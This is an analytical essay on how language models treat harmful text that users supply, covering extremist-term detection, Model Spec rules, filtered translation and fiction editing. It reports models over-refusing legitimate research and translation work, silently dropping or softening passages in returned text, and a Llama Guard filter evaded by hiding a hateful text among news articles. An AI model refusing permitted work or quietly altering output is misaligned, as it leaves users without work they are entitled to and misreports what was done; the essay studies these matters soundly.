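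Adding forum posts to the instructions didn't consistently improve F1. It made most models more likely to answer yes, which raised recall (the share of in-group terms that the model caught) but lowered precision (the share of flagged words that were in-group terms). De Kock and colleagues suggest that this happened because the prompt named the posts' forum, which linked the word to the group. The instructions already named the forum without the posts, so the posts must have strengthened an existing link. An ordinary word like "permeated", one of the rejected words, may look more suspicious after ten posts by extremists who use it. A moderator who added posts for this task could therefore expect the model to wrongly flag more words.

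Retrieval scores were similar, but the researchers scored only one target word in each post. If the target was "permeated" and the model listed "soy", for example, they checked only that "permeated" was not on the list. A model could list a dozen other ordinary words without losing points, so this test doesn't measure how many false alarms a full post would produce.

### What ten posts add to a definition

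The posts helped much more with decoding terms. Llama-3.3-70B, the only model tested on this task, defined 300 terms from each forum under each framing, and experts rated the 2,400 definitions. For Incels, they rated 44.7% correct with the bare definition prompt and 90.3% with full instructions and ten posts.

That increase combines the effects of the instructions and the posts, but the ten-post prompts also did substantially better than instructions alone. A defense that deleted the harmful posts would have removed information the model needed.

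For Stormfront, one post helped a great deal, but ten helped little more than one, and the model reached 73.5%. The researchers think this is because Stormfront relies more on acronyms and symbols, whose meaning often can't be worked out from context. One post ended with "KLASP", short for "Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle". Llama expanded this as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount", which fits the sentence but is wrong. A glossary entry would have corrected the error, but more posts like that one might not have.

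A researcher who adds sample posts for a term to a prompt should check that at least some of them use its coded meaning. The experts had identified "apache" as a reference to a transphobic meme, but in all ten of its sample posts the word referred to actual helicopters.

### Removing toxic text from training data

De Kock and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to developers' common practice of removing toxic text from training data so that their models won't produce it. They argue that this also makes models worse at monitoring extremists, because the models have seen too little extremist writing. They suggest developing separate models for generating text and for monitoring hate.

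To support this, they took a small model already trained on social media posts and trained it further on about nine million posts from each forum. They then taught it to rate texts in a separate dataset of radical content, mostly jihadist and alt-right. The forum training raised its F1 score for judging how urgently an English text called for intervention from 64.6% to 66.7%, and its score for judging how radical a text was from 56.4% to 60.0%. The incel posts alone raised the urgency score to 68.1%, even though the dataset was mostly about other ideologies, while the Stormfront posts alone lowered it slightly. Results in French were mixed, probably because most of the forum posts are in English.

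This is reasonable evidence that extremist text can help a small classifier, but much weaker evidence that removing toxic text harmed the large models. Testing that would require training the same model with and without the removed text. The researchers also didn't train a comparison model on millions of ordinary forum posts, which might have helped simply by teaching the model informal writing.

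Large models may also have seen more extremist text than the argument assumes. In *Beyond the pale*, Nikolaev and Mattheis (2026) searched a random sample of 200,000 documents from Dolma, an open collection of training text. De Kock and colleagues cite Dolma as one of their sources on the removal of toxic text, but Qwen 3.5 still flagged 526 documents in the sample as extremist under at least one of three definitions. GPT-4o mini also classified 241 of these as extremist. Nikolaev and Mattheis estimate that the full collection probably includes hundreds of thousands of documents with extremist content or hate speech.

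Some of the flagged documents were false alarms. Mattheis, an expert on extremist speech, read 30 documents that Gemma 4 had flagged and GPT-4o mini had confirmed. Ten contained extremist narratives, and six were hate speech without such narratives. Four were news articles about extremism or terrorism, which the models had apparently mistaken for extremist content.

Llama-3.3-70B did worst in this search. It flagged 1,356 documents under one definition of extremism but only 1,262 when a document could meet any of the three definitions, although the broader test should flag at least as many. GPT-4o mini confirmed less than a quarter of the 1,262. Llama ran in a compressed form in this search, which may have hurt its performance, but its success at defining incel terms doesn't mean it can recognize an extremist document.

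### A few refusals, and many in another study

In the decoding task, Llama sometimes refused to define a term because it "contains hate speech and is not suitable for discussion". De Kock and colleagues report that this happened in only "a small number of cases", mainly with the bare definition prompt. They note that this prompt, unlike the others, did not include the research motivation.

The wording of the prompts makes that explanation less certain. The bare prompt also gave a research purpose: "The goal of this work is to investigate in-group language within online groups." The fuller prompts changed "online groups" to "online extremist groups" and named the forum, with a short description such as "an online anti-women community". So the explanation of why the word was offensive may have reduced the refusals, rather than the research purpose. If so, Llama was more willing to answer the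 more alarming prompt. With so few refusals, the difference could also be partly due to chance.

The study wasn't designed to measure refusals. The experts who rated the definitions had a "No Answer" label, but it covered nonsensical answers as well as refusals. The result also comes from a single open model that is now old.

Refusals occurred mainly when the prompt contained no forum posts, which is still mildly encouraging. Ten posts from an extremist forum evidently didn't make Llama much more likely to refuse. But each post was at most 300 characters long, so the ten came to no more than 3,000 characters, and the prompt had no series of questions and answers for the model to continue. The study didn't test a prompt with 200 posts, each paired with a definition, which would be much closer to a many-shot attack.

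In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers had far more trouble with a different kind of distressing text. They asked language models to find themes in interviews with survivors of firearm violence. On average, the models refused 44% of requests, even though the prompts said the requests came from researchers. The refusal rate varied widely, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points.

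The most common objection in the models' refusals was that the survivors' descriptions of violence were too graphic. Some refusals stated that the model wouldn't discuss content that glorifies violence. One racial slur almost always led to a refusal, although the interviewees used it without the hostility that makes it a slur. This was an unusual confusion of use with mention, because the interviewees did use the word.

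The researchers sorted the reasons for refusal by searching for keywords, so the breakdown is approximate. In their own study of edited posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues found keywords less reliable than a language model for detecting refusals. They asked Llama-3.1-70B twice about each response and counted the response as a refusal if either answer was yes.

The interviews also covered sexual risk among young Black men at high risk of violence, but the analysis left out much of this material because of the refusals. A reader of the resulting themes might conclude that the subject rarely came up.

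The interviews weren't extremist material, so the 44% isn't an estimate of the refusal rate for propaganda. It does show that stating a research purpose isn't always enough to prevent a refusal. There seems to be no comparable 2026 figure for coding or translating extremist texts. The counts in *Beyond the pale* cover only documents that a model flagged, so they wouldn't include a refusal to classify a document.

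### OpenAI's rule on violent extremism

The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* bars the company's models from creating content that "praises, endorses, or aids extremist agendas that promote violence" (OpenAI, 2025). The models may discuss such agendas critically or factually, for example in news reporting, historical analysis or education. Under this rule, a model should explain what ISIS is but refuse to write a pamphlet recruiting young people to join it, even with a disclaimer. The model can instead describe how such pamphlets usually work, which may be what a researcher wanted.

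The same quotation can be acceptable in one answer and a violation in another. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for propaganda that calls an ethnic group "parasites" and an explanation of why it is harmful. The acceptable answer quotes an antisemitic leaflet from the 1930s, identifies it as propaganda and explains that the language is dehumanizing. The unacceptable answer gives the same quotation and its date without criticizing the leaflet.

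Defining "roping" or sorting posts by theme is factual analysis, so the rule should allow both, however hateful the posts are. A researcher should still mark the posts clearly as quotations. OpenAI wants its models to discourage users who show signs of being drawn to extremism, and gives the example of someone who says they are considering joining ISIS. If a researcher pasted in a forum post that said this, without explanation, the model could reasonably think the researcher was considering it and respond with advice instead of a label.

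The case for translation is less clear, since a faithful translation of a recruitment pamphlet is also a recruitment pamphlet. OpenAI's transformation exception would cover translation if extremist propaganda counts as "sensitive content". The document's examples of such content are erotica and gore. Translating extremist texts can also carry legal risks, even if the model's rules allow it.

The extremism rule probably survived the October 29, 2026 revision in some form, though its exact wording may have changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found them similar in philosophy and practice, with the most basic prohibitions unchanged, but this is only indirect evidence about the extremism rule. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The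 2025 examples on extremism have a similar weakness. They contrast a factual question about ISIS with a request for a recruitment pamphlet, but a researcher who needs a folder of real pamphlets translated falls between the two.

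## Editing, translating and continuing violent fiction

A novelist who pastes a violent manuscript into a language model may want it to write the next chapter, which has to match the earlier ones. A rule that let models label harmful text but never imitate it would prevent this, though it would still suit a researcher who wants to understand or translate a recruitment pamphlet.

### Four jobs on one manuscript

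Suppose a novelist has written 200 pages of a crime novel. The narrator, a hired killer who lies to everyone, describes several murders and a long torture scene in short, flat sentences. A gang leader makes speeches full of racial slurs, and in chapter nine the killer builds a bomb. At 300 words a page, the manuscript has 60,000 words, or roughly 80,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the input GPT-6.2 Astra accepts. The novelist could ask for four kinds of help.

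| Job | What the model must learn from the manuscript | Harmful text in the answer | New harmful text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking continuity | Plot: who is dead, who knows what | A few quotations | None |
| Copyediting | Voice, well enough to tell a mistake from a choice | All of the manuscript's | None |
| Translating | Voice and severity | All of it, in another language | None |
| Writing a new chapter | Voice, plot and severity | A violent chapter | The whole chapter |

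Severity here means how graphic or cruel the text is. It matters even when the model adds no new content, because a translator who turned the gang leader's slurs into mild insults would change the character.

Only the new chapter resembles the imitation prompt, because both require the model to continue harmful text. If the manuscript is in a user message, nothing suggests that the assistant wrote it. But if a novelist drafted the book with the model, one chapter per request, the earlier chapters are assistant messages, and the conversation has the same layout as a many-shot attack. A model trained not to copy an assistant's earlier bad behavior, like the one Ackerman and Panickssery fine-tuned, might stop writing in the killer's voice halfway through the book. Their tests didn't include fiction, so this is only a guess.

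### Showing a bomb and explaining one

A murder scene can be horrifying without teaching anyone how to commit murder. But if a bomb-making scene gives the materials, quantities and order of assembly, those instructions would work just as well outside the novel. The scene probably doesn't need them, since the killer's nerves and a neighbor's footsteps on the stairs can create the tension.

The October 2025 *Model Spec* also applies this distinction to text the user supplies. OpenAI lets its models translate the text or improve its grammar, but not fill in missing parts of disallowed content or correct instructions meant for harmful activities. This limit can affect even a continuity check. If a novel's killer uses one ingredient on page 90 and another on page 94, the model can point out the mismatch, but it shouldn't say which one would explode.

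The user's intent also matters. OpenAI's models may calculate the volume of a spherical bomb for someone who simply asks, but not for someone who wants to build one. The criminal intentions in a crime novel belong to its characters, so they shouldn't by themselves be a reason to refuse.

### What the rules allow

OpenAI's 2025 rule on sensitive content bars its models from writing erotica, scenes of illegal or non-consensual sex, and extreme gore. It makes an exception for scientific, historical, news, artistic "or other contexts where sensitive content is appropriate". An ordinary murder scene isn't extreme gore, so it doesn't need the exception, but a torture scene might.

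One of OpenAI's examples suggests a narrower reading of the word "artistic", which seems to cover any novel. A user asks for a steamy story about two people having sex on a train, and the approved answer is a story without explicit details. A request for fiction is therefore not always enough to count as artistic. Two hundred pages of a novel are much better evidence of an artistic purpose than a one-line request, but the example doesn't show how much evidence a model should require.

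The gang leader's speeches are a harder case than the torture. OpenAI's rule against hateful content has an exception for critical, analytical or educational contexts, but it doesn't mention art. A novel that clearly condemns the gang leader might count as critical, but a long, persuasive speech that no other character answers might not. On a literal reading, the model could write the next torture scene but still have to refuse the next speech.

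For the other three jobs, the novelist can also rely on the transformation exception, because the text already exists. OpenAI applies that exception only to "limited requests", and translating half a novel may not qualify.

The rule on gore may have changed since then. Mowshowitz found the basic prohibitions unchanged in the October 29, 2026 edition, but the gore rule was never one of them, and OpenAI said in 2025 that it was exploring ways to allow erotica and gore for adults. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision adjusted some default behaviors and added a subsection on using context to understand what people intend. That subsection should help a novelist whose manuscript makes the purpose obvious.

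Google's published controls for Gemini depend less on the model's judgment of context. Tekgürler (2025), in *LLMs for Translation*, describes a filter that scores each prompt in four categories: hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexually explicit content. Developers using the API can adjust it or turn it off. A novelist might find this simpler than arguing about what is artistic. But Tekgürler points out that Google promotes Gemini for translation without explaining how the filter affects translation.

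### A fifth of a war memoir

Tekgürler's own test suggests that the effect can be large. The test used a 1724 memoir by Osman Agha, an Ottoman, about his 11 years of wartime captivity in Austria. The story is true, but it has much in common with a violent novel, including battles, beatings, an escape and a love affair.

Tekgürler sent the memoir to Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, one sentence at a time. The filter blocked 174 of the 755 Ottoman sentences (23%), even after a second attempt at each one. To check whether the unfamiliar language explained the blocks, Tekgürler repeated the test with a published German translation. The filter blocked 327 of its 1,699 sentences (19%), so the main cause was probably what the sentences described.

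One sentence, in which Osman Agha is beaten and then shackled at a blacksmith's workshop, set off all four of the filter's categories. The Ottoman word for a workshop means a brothel in modern Turkish, which may be why the filter scored the sentence as sexually explicit. With the filter turned off, Gemini correctly translated the word as "forge", using context that the filter apparently couldn't. The filter also gave a high score for sexual content to a sentence in which the narrator accuses a man of sexual assault.

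Even with the filter off, Gemini still did not translate a sexual passage about a fifteen-year-old girl, which is an easy limit to defend. But it also failed to translate a fifteen-year-old's plain statement that she had been assaulted, which a court or an aid worker might need.

Translating a chapter at a time would give the filter more context, but each block could also remove more text. If one flagged sentence blocked a whole passage, and the filter flagged 20% of sentences at random, it would block 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of ten-sentence passages. The real share would be lower because flagged sentences tend to cluster. In the memoir, sexual flags were most common around the love affair, and many of the flags for dangerous content combined with hate speech and harassment came near the capture and the escape.

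A novelist might not notice sentences missing from a translation. Tekgürler warns that software often skips an error and moves on to the next sentence, so the translation would show no sign that a violent line had been dropped. Comparing the number of sentences in the original and the translation would reveal most omissions. Retrying would recover only a few, since the second attempt translated 34 of the 208 Ottoman sentences that had failed the first time.

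### Checking continuity

Models rarely refuse to talk about controversial books. Yu, Knox and Wang (2026), in *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, asked six models about 400 books, half of which people had tried to remove from American schools or libraries. They used 17 prompts and found 30 refusals in 40,800 answers (0.07%). The models were 8 to 15 percentage points more likely to add warnings for the challenged books.

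This is weak evidence about a continuity check, because the prompts gave only a title and an author, while a model checking the crime novel has to read the torture scene. The models in *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* did read accounts of violence and refused 44% of the time, but a model may treat a survivor's interview more cautiously than a thriller. Results as far apart as 0.07% and 44% give little basis for predicting how often a model would refuse the novelist.

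### Softening without refusing

Even if a model rarely refuses to copyedit, it may not return the text intact. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) collected 23,347 sentences containing slang or slurs and had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each one three times, without asking it to tone anything down. The model refused only 232 of the 70,041 requests (0.3%).

Ten linguists then rated a sample of originals and paraphrases without knowing which was which. They used a scale of 1 (formal or polite), 2 (informal), 3 (derogatory) and 4 (taboo).

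| Original sentence | Average change after paraphrasing |
|---|---|
| Formal or polite | +0.16 |
| Informal | −0.38 |
| Derogatory | −0.87 |
| Taboo | −1.70 |

A taboo sentence therefore ended up at 2.3 on average, much closer to informal than to taboo. Some of the drop may come from disagreement between the linguists, since a sentence rated 4 can only stay the same or fall. The small rise at the polite end could have the same cause. But disagreement is unlikely to explain a drop of 1.7 levels.

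GPT-4o mini wrote three paraphrases of a sentence that began with a homophobic slur. Two replaced the slur with "individual", and the third left it out. A fictional gang leader who talked like that would sound stiff and impersonal.

Copyediting should do less damage than paraphrasing, which has to change the wording. Asking a model to repeat a text word for word is a cleaner test, because any change is an error. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) applied this test to texts such as Wikipedia's page on the "Weinstein effect", which lists people accused of sexual harassment or assault. Some models refused openly. Others gave a "neutral" summary instead, or returned the text with passages missing, which was most common with GPT-5.

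For someone editing a book, missing passages are worse than a refusal because the file looks finished. The novelist can find them by comparing the edited file with the original in a word processor. A translation is much harder to check this way, especially if the novelist can't read the other language.

Yuan and colleagues describe a reward for GPT-5 that multiplies helpfulness by safety, which could encourage such cuts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a grader gives a faithful edit of the torture scene 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, and a softened edit 0.7 and 0.9. The rewards would be 0.20 for the faithful edit and 0.63 for the softened one, so training would favor the softened edit. But a grader that recognized the artistic context might give the faithful edit full marks for safety, and the study of repeated text didn't show that this training caused GPT-5's cuts.

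### Writing the next chapter

Safety training discourages much of what makes a crime novel work. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) makes this point about a dataset study that counted anything sexual, threatening or insulting as toxic language, without which "a novel would be rather dull".

The most direct test of villains comes from Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Too Good to be Bad*. They took 800 characters from existing fiction, 200 at each of four moral levels, and gave models a profile of the character and a description of the scene. They told the model that it was an expert actor and had it continue the scene in character. A language model then listed every place where the portrayal didn't fit the character and gave each a penalty of 1 to 5 points. The final score was

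S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dₘ + 0.15T

where D is the total of the penalties, Dₘ is the largest one and T is the number of turns of dialogue.

Across all the models, the average score was 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop is between flawed but good characters and egoists, so the models already struggle with characters who are selfish but don't set out to hurt anyone. Among villains, the average penalty was higher for deceitful characters (3.54) than for cruel ones (3.33). In one scene where two fantasy rulers were supposed to manipulate each other, Claude Opus 4.1 had them trade insults and start shoving instead.

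For the crime novel, this suggests that a model might write the killer's violence well but fail to write convincing lies, so a bloodier chapter could still be a worse match for the manuscript.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training for models' lower scores at playing villains, but their evidence is mixed. Claude Opus 4.1 was near the top of a general chatbot ranking but came 16th out of 18 at playing villains, which fits their explanation. But the two lowest places went to DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, which they don't single out for strict safety training. Villains described as loyal also had a higher average penalty (3.74) than deceitful ones, and safety training is unlikely to suppress loyalty. The scoring formula also gives more points for longer dialogues. If models wrote four fewer turns of dialogue for villains than for paragons, that alone would account for the gap in scores.

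*Narrative Flattening* (2026) is closer to the novelist's request because it used models to continue the openings of human-written stories, including some from the *New Yorker*. It reports that post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a helpful and safe assistant, narrows the range of themes, emotions and styles in the continuations. The study doesn't treat calmer writing as worse. Calmer writing wouldn't hurt many stories, but it would probably weaken a torture scene.

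Other studies found a similar tendency in model-generated stories. In *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025), characters in machine-written science fiction got along better than those in human-written stories. The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) describes machine-written stories as uniformly more positive and less intense than human ones.

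A long manuscript might correct much of this. If a model can learn how a moderator applies a policy from 200 decided cases, it may learn how this killer talks from 200 pages of flat, brutal sentences. The same pages could also make the model more likely to refuse, or trigger a filter that a short scene would not. None of these studies tested either possibility with a book-length input. Tekgürler used a whole book but gave the model only one sentence at a time, and Yi and colleagues used single scenes.

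A novelist with a finished book could run a simple version of the test by having the model write the same chapter from the preceding 10 pages, then 50, then 200. Readers could compare each attempt with the real chapter for voice and severity, and the novelist could count how often the model refused.

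## Two opposite rules for harmful material the user supplies

Suppose an analyst has a recruitment leaflet from a violent extremist group. It calls an ethnic minority parasites and tells young readers how to join. The analyst could ask a model to identify which of a platform's five rules the leaflet breaks, or to translate it into English. OpenAI's published rules allow the first request and probably the second. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, published in March 2026, Chu, Qu and colleagues argue instead that a model should stop when it finds harmful material inside an innocent task.

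### The transformation exception

In the October 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI divides the content its models shouldn't normally write into three classes.

| Class | Examples | May the model write it? | May the model transform the user's copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Sexual content involving minors | Never | No |
| Restricted | Weapon instructions, private personal data | No, whatever the context | Yes, within limits |
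| Sensitive | Erotica, gore | In some contexts, such as medicine or history | Yes, within limits |

The transformation exception lets a model translate, paraphrase, summarize, classify, encode or format text the user supplies, or correct its grammar. Without the exception, a model could not translate the leaflet, because OpenAI treats a translation of disallowed content as the same content.

OpenAI's main reason is that the user already has the text, so a transformed copy adds very little risk. Other tools can also do much of this work, such as translation and spell-checking. OpenAI explicitly lists content moderation and annotation (adding labels to data) as legitimate uses, which covers the labeling prompt.

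The exception overrides only the rules on restricted and sensitive content. OpenAI's rules on extremism and hate come after the heading for sensitive content, which suggests that the leaflet belongs in that class. If it doesn't, the model is allowed to label it but not to translate it.

The model may output only material drawn from the user's own text. An engineer with 100 real hateful posts can have the model label them but can't have it write a new one, because OpenAI makes no exception for research or any other good cause. Paraphrasing loosens this limit, since five paraphrases of each post would give the engineer 500 extra training examples. The main obstacle is that OpenAI allows only "limited requests" to transform user-supplied text and doesn't say how many that is.

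The user also has to supply the text itself, so a title or a link isn't enough. As with the novelist's bomb scene, the model must not fill in missing details or fix errors in instructions for causing harm.

The ban on sexual content involving minors could hinder people who moderate reports of child abuse, because OpenAI counts classifying as a transformation and doesn't say whether a bare label would be acceptable. OpenAI does allow non-graphic accounts of abuse, so a model could translate a fifteen-year-old's plain statement about being assaulted, which Gemini failed to do in Tekgürler's test.

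OpenAI relies heavily on measures outside the model to catch misuse, such as blocking particular requests and monitoring for unusual activity, reasoning that a model often has too little context to judge. Its two worked examples are much easier cases than the leaflet. One user asks the model to translate a question about buying cannabis into German, and another asks it to extract names and phone numbers from an alumni directory.

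### The 2026 revision and Anthropic's approach

The exception is older than the 2025 edition. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, Mowshowitz summarized an earlier edition that had the same three classes and the same permission to transform restricted and sensitive content.

The exception probably remained after the revision of October 29, 2026, since Mowshowitz found little practical change, though its wording may be different. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of the detailed style rules, which are unrelated to the exception.

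Two changes could affect how a model handles the leaflet, in opposite ways. According to Newsroom America, minimizing harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of what a model does. Translating propaganda foreseeably brings it new readers, so a model might now be less likely to translate it. But in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns that a model risks paternalism if it decides for itself what people really want or what society should choose, which favors translating the leaflet.

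OpenAI's models don't always follow the Model Spec. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and the 2025 edition contains the same admission. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, which OpenAI's rules prohibit. GPT-5's refusals to classify posts in Sun and colleagues' test are probably another example.

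Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action, and thinks the 2026 revision may have widened the difference. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI argues that AI needs a clear public framework for its behavior. A named exception is clear and public, so a moderator can look it up before building a tool. An approach based on character leaves more to the model's judgment, which could help with unusual cases but makes any one answer harder to predict.

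Claude's behavior is a poor guide to what Anthropic intends here, because a separate filter may have caused many of Claude Fable 5's failures as a judge in Azime and colleagues' test.

### The case for stopping

Chu and colleagues expect a conscientious person who finds terrorist material in a routine job to stop and report the problem, so they think a well-aligned model should do the same. They call the risk that the model will carry on and produce harmful text "in-content harm risk".

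This contradicts Im and colleagues' definition of a false refusal, under which toxic text never justifies refusing an acceptable task.

To test models, Chu and colleagues had a model without the usual safety restrictions write 2,500 answers to harmful questions. They kept the 1,357 that OpenAI's moderation service flagged, which averaged about 311 tokens and fell into ten categories, such as hate, self-harm and graphic violence. They paired each text with each of nine tasks and gave the resulting 12,213 prompts to each of nine models. The same service judged the models' answers.

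The table gives the share of harmful answers for each task, averaged over the models. The last column shows how OpenAI's 2025 rules apply to the researchers' instructions.

| Task | Instruction | Harmful answers | Covered by OpenAI's exception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Translate into traditional Chinese | 51.2% | Yes |
| Summarization | Write a detailed summary | 40.0% | Yes |
| Explanation | Explain with examples | 35.2% | Partly |
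| Story writing | Write a story based on the text | 32.5% | No |
| Polishing | Polish the text | 31.9% | Yes, unless it refines dangerous details |
| Extension | Add to the text | 26.8% | No |
| Dissemination | Suggest ways to spread the ideas | 14.5% | No |
| Style writing | Write posts about an invented ethnic group in the text's style | 9.5% | No |
| Topic writing | Write posts about that group on the text's topic | 7.1% | No |

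For each model and task, the rate is the share of texts that led to a harmful answer. Averaged over the nine tasks, it was 35.5% for GPT-5.2, 38.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.3% for Llama 3.

The researchers also counted, for each text, how many of the nine tasks produced a harmful answer. The average count should be nine times the average rate, and for GPT-5.2 it is (9 × 0.355 = 3.195). For Llama 3, the published count is 0.178, which implies a rate of 2.0% instead of 4.3%. By either figure, Llama 3 produced the fewest harmful answers.

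### What counts as harmful

These are rates of harmful answers, so they don't show how often a model refused. A model could get a low rate by refusing, softening the text or writing nonsense, while a model that always translated hateful texts faithfully would get the highest rate.

The moderation service's categories are also broader than OpenAI's rules for its models. Its violence category covers any depiction of death, violence or injury, which includes much fiction, history and news. The *Model Spec* bars only extreme gore. Texts with graphic violence produced harmful answers on an average of 4.8 of the nine tasks, more than any other category, but some of those answers may not have broken any of OpenAI's rules. Hateful texts produced the fewest, at 0.9. In a sample of 600 answers, the service's labels matched human annotators' labels about 81% of the time.

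None of the nine tasks required labeling a text, so the study is not evidence that models mishandle moderation. The researchers relied on labels themselves when they selected their texts with the moderation service and had two people check a sample of 400.

Chu and colleagues checked whether using machine-written texts had affected these conclusions. They had models rewrite real posts from the forum 4chan and compared 184 pairs in which both versions were harmful. The results were nearly the same. GPT-5.2, for example, gave harmful answers on an average of 3.27 tasks for the real posts and 3.20 for the rewritten ones.

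The lack of context is a bigger limitation. Each prompt contained a harmful text and a short instruction, with no policy and no sign of who was asking. The researchers acknowledge that real requests may differ in tone, length and purpose, and advise caution about the exact rates.

They also argue that none of the refusals they wanted were excessive, because texts this severe shouldn't appear even in an educational context. This is hard to accept, since moderators, historians and courts often must handle the worst material. But they warn that a model trained to stop might wrongly refuse to explain what a slur means.

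### Tasks on which the two rules agree

OpenAI's exception clearly covers only three of the nine tasks. Adding to a hateful text, suggesting ways to spread it or writing new posts in its style goes beyond transforming it, so a model that follows OpenAI's rules shouldn't do them either.

Gemini 3 Pro's results on style writing are therefore worrying under both rules. It gave a harmful answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.2. Gemini's harmful answers averaged only 1.8 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how closely they followed the supplied text. Most of the harm was evidently new writing, so a single pasted text was often enough to make Gemini imitate it.

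OpenAI's requirement to use only the user's material may not prevent this kind of imitation. In a smaller test with hateful texts, Chu and colleagues asked models for posts about a fictional character, telling them either to rely only on the supplied text or to use their own knowledge as well. Relying only on the text raised GPT-4 Turbo's rate of harmful posts by 32 percentage points. A model that applies the claims in a hateful text to a new target draws on the user's material but still writes a new attack. OpenAI's rule against adding disallowed content should prevent this, but a model that checks only where its material came from might miss the violation.

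The researchers also note that GPT-5.2 did worse than the much older GPT-4 Turbo, which averaged 21.7%, and take this as evidence that newer models are not always safer. Some of the increase could come from GPT-5.2 following the transformation exception, but not all of it. The exception clearly covers only three of the nine tasks, and for texts about violence GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers on an average of 7.25.

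### Asking for a safety check

Chu and colleagues then asked six older models to check a text for violations before translating it. They used 94 hateful texts, and people judged the results. The rate of harmful translations was below 5% for five of the models and fell from 100% to 27.7% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The instruction still told the models to complete the translation after the check, so most of them evidently refused without being told to.

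The researchers conclude that models can recognize harmful text but don't always do so while doing another task. The results are reasonable evidence for that claim, but they don't show that the check is a good safeguard. Every text was hateful, so a model that refused to translate anything would have had a perfect score. A fairer test would include harmless texts that look hateful, such as a victim's account that quotes abuse.

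A moderator's request for a label is already a kind of safety check, because the model has to recognize the harm to answer, and it doesn't have to stop afterward. But a moderator who asks for a label and a translation in the same prompt might get only the label. Separate prompts could avoid this, though the study didn't test it.

Further tests on the same six models are more relevant to long prompts. The researchers built inputs from ten passages, about 1,000 tokens in all. When they raised the harmful share from 10% to 100%, the rate of harmful translations fell by 29 to 49 percentage points for four of the models. GPT-4 Turbo's rate also fell, by 30 points, when an input contained five different hateful texts instead of five copies of one.

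More harmful text usually made these models less likely to produce a harmful translation, whereas in a many-shot attack it has the opposite effect. This is probably because the inputs contained only text to translate and no examples of an assistant complying. A moderator's 200 different posts resemble the inputs with the lowest rates of harmful translation, which suggests that a request to translate all of them would often fail. A request to label them might do better, because the labels in the prompt would show the model what to do.

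Filters can enforce the stopping rule from outside the model, but they may block legitimate users and miss people who disguise their requests. Chu and colleagues put Llama Guard 2, a filter from Meta, in front of GPT-5.2. It blocked every harmful translation when the hateful text was alone in the prompt, but when they placed the text among three ordinary news articles, 95.7% of the translations were harmful. An analyst who openly pastes in a leaflet would therefore be blocked, while someone who hides it among news stories would usually get a translation. OpenAI's moderation service was much more effective in the same test, where only 5.3% of the translations were harmful.

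Checking the input in pieces of up to 300 words reduced Llama Guard 2's failures to 17.0%. It would probably also block more prompts from honest users, because one hateful post could be enough to block a long batch.

### Translators and a prosecution

Chu and colleagues support their view by comparing models with human translators. They cite the code of ethics of the International Association of Professional Translators and Interpreters, which they say requires members to refuse material that could harm the public interest, the law or the profession, such as text about making weapons.

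A duty to protect the public interest doesn't imply a duty to refuse every harmful text. Translating the leaflet for a prosecutor or a moderation team would serve the public, while translating it for the group's recruiters would harm the public. So the code, as the researchers describe it, supports a rule based on what the translation is for. A human translator can ask who the client is and turn down the job without stopping anyone else from taking it. A model has to rely mostly on what the user types, and if its developer trains it to refuse, it will refuse a very large number of people.

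Their legal example has a similar weakness. Mehanna, an American, was convicted of providing material support to al-Qaeda, and the conduct in the case included translating extremist books and videos into English for a website. The case shows that translation can be part of a crime, but the crime was supporting a terrorist organization. A researcher who translates the same book to study it isn't doing that. The conviction is a good reason to consider where a translation will go, but it doesn't justify refusing every request for one.

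It also shows a limit of the exception, which doesn't override OpenAI's separate rule that models should operate within applicable law. If translating a text for a particular group were illegal, the model shouldn't do it, even though translation is on the list. But the model can't detect that the rule applies unless the user mentions the group.

### When a translation adds risk

OpenAI's premise that the user already has the text works well for spell-checking, where the user can read both versions. It is weaker for translation, because someone with weapon instructions in a language they can't read doesn't yet have the knowledge in them. A recruiter who understands a propaganda leaflet may still want it in English so that other people can read it. Chu and colleagues make this point with a text about ways to bully people, which becomes a risk to French speakers once a model translates it into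 French.

The existence of other translation tools is a better argument, but its strength depends on the text. A clumsy translation of instructions may be nearly as useful as a good one, so refusing would prevent little. Recruitment leaflets are probably much less persuasive when translated clumsily, so a strong language model could add more to them.

A simple calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Let q be the share of translation requests from people who will use the result to do harm, and let a be the share of those people who couldn't get an equally good translation elsewhere. If H is the harm that one such translation does and B is the benefit of one honest translation, allowing translations does more good than harm when

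(1 − q)B > qaH

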